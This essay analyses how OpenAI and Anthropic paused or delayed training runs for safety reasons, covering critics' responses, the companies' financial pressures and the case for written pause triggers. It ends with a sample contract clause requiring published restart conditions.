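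Developers may be slow to agree on an approach to pacing. Altman has explained to employees three pacing ideas that the industry has discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* expressed doubt that all the leading developers could agree on one.

### How others responded

Within hours of the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know that the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its interests, such as ones that burden smaller competitors.

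The companies have partly met Sacks's own test. OpenAI paused within two weeks, though it did so after an incident and not simply to set an example. Anthropic waited 11 weeks and acted after the midterm elections, which counts against the idea that its delay was an election stunt. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, because Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also called for new laws. But a company that wanted only to burden its competitors would have little reason to slow itself first. The six-week delay is modest evidence of good faith, and it would be stronger evidence if outsiders could confirm it.

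President Trump took the opposite side in September, telling reporters after OpenAI's second halt that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Companies that paused could not expect the government to hold their competitors back.

In August, some OpenAI shareholders were disappointed that its revenue had grown by only 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was above $11.5 billion. These results cover the months before the first halt, so they don't show what the delays cost, but they do show the pressure OpenAI was under while it kept its largest run on hold. In September, Altman said that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

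Delays on this scale are far too short for those who think the danger is extreme. Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks many years of slower development are necessary, and six weeks at one company contributes almost nothing toward that unless it leads to something larger.

Mowshowitz is also unpersuaded by Anthropic's broader strategy. He thinks Amodei has to assume that good management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic hopes to pull other companies towards better practices by leading the field, but in Mowshowitz's view its best practices are still "woefully inadequate", and it could exert the same influence from second place. He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but writes that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes dictate its choices in ways outsiders cannot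 easily see.

The last possibility is the hardest to exclude here. A developer might delay pretraining because its security is too weak, because its chips are late, or because a smaller experiment gave poor results, and all three produce the same gap in the schedule.

### What January can show

As of early December, Anthropic's new start date is still ahead, so nobody yet knows how long the delay will last or whether the company will meet its higher standard. If pretraining starts in January and Anthropic describes the improvements it made, readers will be able to compare them with the reasons it gave in November. The delay will look much like an ordinary schedule change if the run starts without that description.

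A second postponement would be the best evidence that the standard really constrains Anthropic, since the company would be giving up more time after its competitors had seen it stop. An early start would be a bad sign, particularly if it followed a competitor's release. The six METR employees working inside Anthropic could settle several of these questions by reporting when the run began, what Anthropic used the reserved chips for in the meantime, and whether the reassigned staff had returned to their old teams.

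They will find it harder to judge whether six weeks was enough. Karnofsky thought that protecting models against state-backed attackers in time might require a pause of years. Anthropic may have had a more modest goal, such as finishing security improvements already under way. Without a published target, Anthropic can call almost any progress on security a success.

### Whether discretion makes written limits unnecessary

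The delays support relying on discretion. OpenAI stopped in September without anyone having to enforce a contract, and the danger it faced was a failed assumption about its own systems, which few drafters would have listed as a capability threshold. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could define in advance the circumstances that justify a pause, and OpenAI's experience suggests he was at least partly right about triggers.

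It gives much less support to letting executives decide when to restart. They are the ones the delay hurts, and in August and November they had not published a standard that could hold them back. The September pause had the clearest conditions, but it still left OpenAI to judge whether it had met them.

The evidence is also lopsided, because outsiders usually learn about a danger only if it led a company to stop. All the known delays lasted weeks or a few months, so they are very weak evidence of what either company would do if making a model safe took two years.

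Written triggers also make announced delays more believable. Suppose a developer's schedule slips eight times, twice because of a real danger and six times for ordinary reasons. If the developer describes all eight as safety delays, it is right only a quarter of the time. Now suppose it may use that description only when a published trigger has tripped. If the trigger trips in both dangerous cases and, by coincidence, in one of the others, the description is right two thirds of the time. This also helps the developer, because competitors and regulators have more reason to respond to its announcements.

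A drafter can keep the flexibility that OpenAI used in September and still ask for a public restart condition:

> 12. If Larkfield holds back a model or a training run for a safety reason that clauses 1 to 11 do not cover, it will publish the notice in Annex F within three days. The notice will give the original start date and the standard Larkfield intends to meet. Larkfield may end such a stop when it chooses, but must then state whether it has met that standard, and the outside reviewer will publish an opinion on the statement. If Larkfield does not publish the notice in time, it may not later call the delay a safety measure.

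The clause does not oblige Larkfield to stop, so it should not discourage the company from acting on an unforeseen danger. Some standards will concern security weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and Larkfield can describe these standards in general terms and give the reviewer the details. The clause's last sentence prevents Larkfield from later relabelling an ordinary delay as a safety measure to win praise for caution.

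Under this clause, Anthropic would have published its original start date and its new security standard within three days of deciding to delay. In January, METR could have compared the standard with what Anthropic had built.
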